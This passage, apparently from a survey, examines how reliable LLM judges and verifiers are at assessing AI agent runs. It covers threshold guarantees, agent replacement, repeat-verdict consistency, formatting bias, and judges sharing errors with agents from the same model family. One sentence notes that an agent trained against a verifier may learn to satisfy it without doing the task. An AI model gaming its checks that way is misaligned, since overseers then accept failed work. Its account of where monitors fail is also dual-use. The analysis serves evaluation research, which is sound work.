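In tests on six sets of maths and knowledge questions with three agents, the method kept the false alarm rate within the chosen limit each time. On HotpotQA, whose questions take several steps to answer, the limit was 40%, and the method caught 78% of failures and flagged 31% of successes. Applying a cutoff of 0.4 to the raw scores caught 84% of failures but flagged 60% of successes.

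A 40% limit would be far too lax for a support desk. The verifiers were also weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70, and the guarantee does not make them better at finding failures. The guarantee limits false alarms but not false acceptances. A shop more worried about missed failures could swap the roles of success and failure to limit false acceptances instead.

### When the agent is replaced

The guarantee assumes that the calibration runs and the later runs are independent samples from the same source. A new agent breaks this assumption. Suppose it looks up every order twice, and the verifier scores repeated lookups poorly. Sound runs that used to peak at 3 might now peak at 8, above the threshold of 7.4. The false alarm rate could then be far above 5%, and the method would give no warning.

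A new agent that takes more steps has more chances to cross the threshold. The method reuses its last classifier for steps beyond those it learned from. The experiments don't show how much this hurts accuracy, because they used one agent and one verifier for each set of questions and drew the calibration and test runs from the same pool.

To restore the guarantee, the shop would have to label at least 59 successful runs by the new agent and set a new threshold. The guarantee holds for any way of computing the suspicion value, so the shop could keep the old classifiers, but the verifier might then catch fewer failures.

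*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of correcting each agent's success rate for a judge's mistakes, using the judge's error rates on the other agents. On web-browsing runs that Lù and colleagues had experts label, this produced biases from +9.7 to −18.6 percentage points, so an agent that succeeds half the time could appear to succeed about 60% or 31% of the time. The paper uses these figures to motivate its method, not as new evidence, and warns that they don't show that longer runs alone cause the problem.

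Verifiers may well be less accurate on longer runs, but there is little direct evidence. *BabelJudge* (2026) proposes a test that pads the record of a run with redundant steps and checks whether a judge prefers the longer version. This could reveal a bias towards length, but not whether the judge would miss one wrong payment among several hundred steps.

An agent trained against a verifier may learn to satisfy it without doing the task, so the verifier's accuracy on ordinary runs may not hold for that agent.

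### The same trace, judged again

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same report. Smyth and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the agent's report on each of their 774 incomplete file reviews eight times. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reports, and individual verdicts matched the majority for their report 97.7% of the time.

*AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether agents recognise risks and act on them, reports similar consistency. Three judges each assessed 243 samples three times. Each judge gave the same verdict all three times in 86.6–98.8% of cases, depending on the judge and the question. The judges ran at temperature 0, which is meant to minimise randomness but does not by itself guarantee the same verdict every time.

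*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found much less stability in judges of ordinary model answers. On average, a majority vote needed 11 trials to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 trials. Part of the difference may be that choosing between two similar answers is often a close call, while a false claim to have read every file is usually obvious from the text.

Repeated votes reduce random variation but not systematic error. Mohammadi's smaller judge flagged all 100 clean runs, so more votes from it would hardly have helped. Paired discrimination exposes this kind of failure.

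### New formats and new judge models

A software update can change the format of a trace without changing the facts in it. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of stress tests for judges, found that formatting changes reduced reliability more than semantic changes did. If two agents format their output differently, a judge could therefore favour one because of its formatting rather than its work.

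*AgentVidBench* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with agents that answer questions about videos. An existing scoring method marked down valid trajectories because their logs used frame numbers instead of minutes and seconds. The benchmark therefore gives its judge a list of milestones, which specify the evidence an agent needs but not how to find it. The judge scores five aspects of the trajectory, including whether the agent found the evidence and whether its answer follows from it. It doesn't receive the correct answer, though a milestone can contain part of the evidence, such as the model code on a laptop.

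To check the milestones, An and colleagues had the judge score trajectories twice, once with the milestones and once with the original human explanations. The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.762, ranging from 0.656 for understanding the task to 0.837 for faithful reasoning. They take this as evidence that the milestones preserve the important information. But with a correlation of 0.762, many scores could still change with the reference text. And because both sets of scores come from a judge, comparing them can't show whether either set is right.

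The judge also scores models that watch the video once and answer without tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 this way, the same as in one of the workflows with tools. There were no tool calls to examine, so the judge had to rely on the model's written reasoning, which is asserted evidence.

Replacing the judge's model can change what kind of mistakes the judge makes, as well as how many. On the hardest phone-agent runs, Wang and colleagues found that different models had opposite weaknesses, with one tending to reject sound runs. *Judge Reliability Harness* reports a similar split on agent transcripts, where some judges missed subtle violations that the testers had inserted and others penalised transcripts in which the problems had been corrected. A team that switches to a more lenient judge could therefore see fewer flags and wrongly conclude that its agent had improved.

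### When the agent and the judge come from the same family

A judge may favour agents built on its own model, but the evidence is mixed: *WebVoyager* found signs of this and *iOSWorld* did not.

The two models could also make the same errors without any favouritism. Suppose the refund agent misreads the shop's policy as applying the restocking fee only to opened goods. A judge with the same tendency would approve the $120 refund for the same reason. If an agent makes a certain mistake in 20% of runs and the judge independently misses 20% of those mistakes, the mistake goes undetected in 4% of runs. If the judge shares the misunderstanding and misses them all, it goes undetected in 20% of runs.

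To measure this, researchers would have to compare how often a judge misses the same kinds of fault in runs by related and unrelated agents. Most studies that address the issue only take precautions. *AgentLTL* (2026), which checks traces against procedural rules, for example, used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a judge because none of the agents in the study ran on that model.

An unrelated judge can still be inaccurate. In that study, the judge read 1,917 traces and decided whether each one supported every factual claim in the agent's answer. A rule-based check also tested the answers for support in the trace. The judge approved 6.4% of the answers and the rule approved 20.9%. They agreed on 77.6% of the answers, but both rejected most of them, so they would often have agreed by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09.

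The paper's explanation is that the judge was stricter and treated passing the rule as necessary but not sufficient for approval. If so, every answer the judge approved would also have passed the rule, and the two would have agreed on 85.5% of the answers. The actual agreement was lower, which implies that about 60% of the answers the judge approved had failed the rule. Either the two checks measure different things or at least one of them is often wrong, and finding out which would require human labels.
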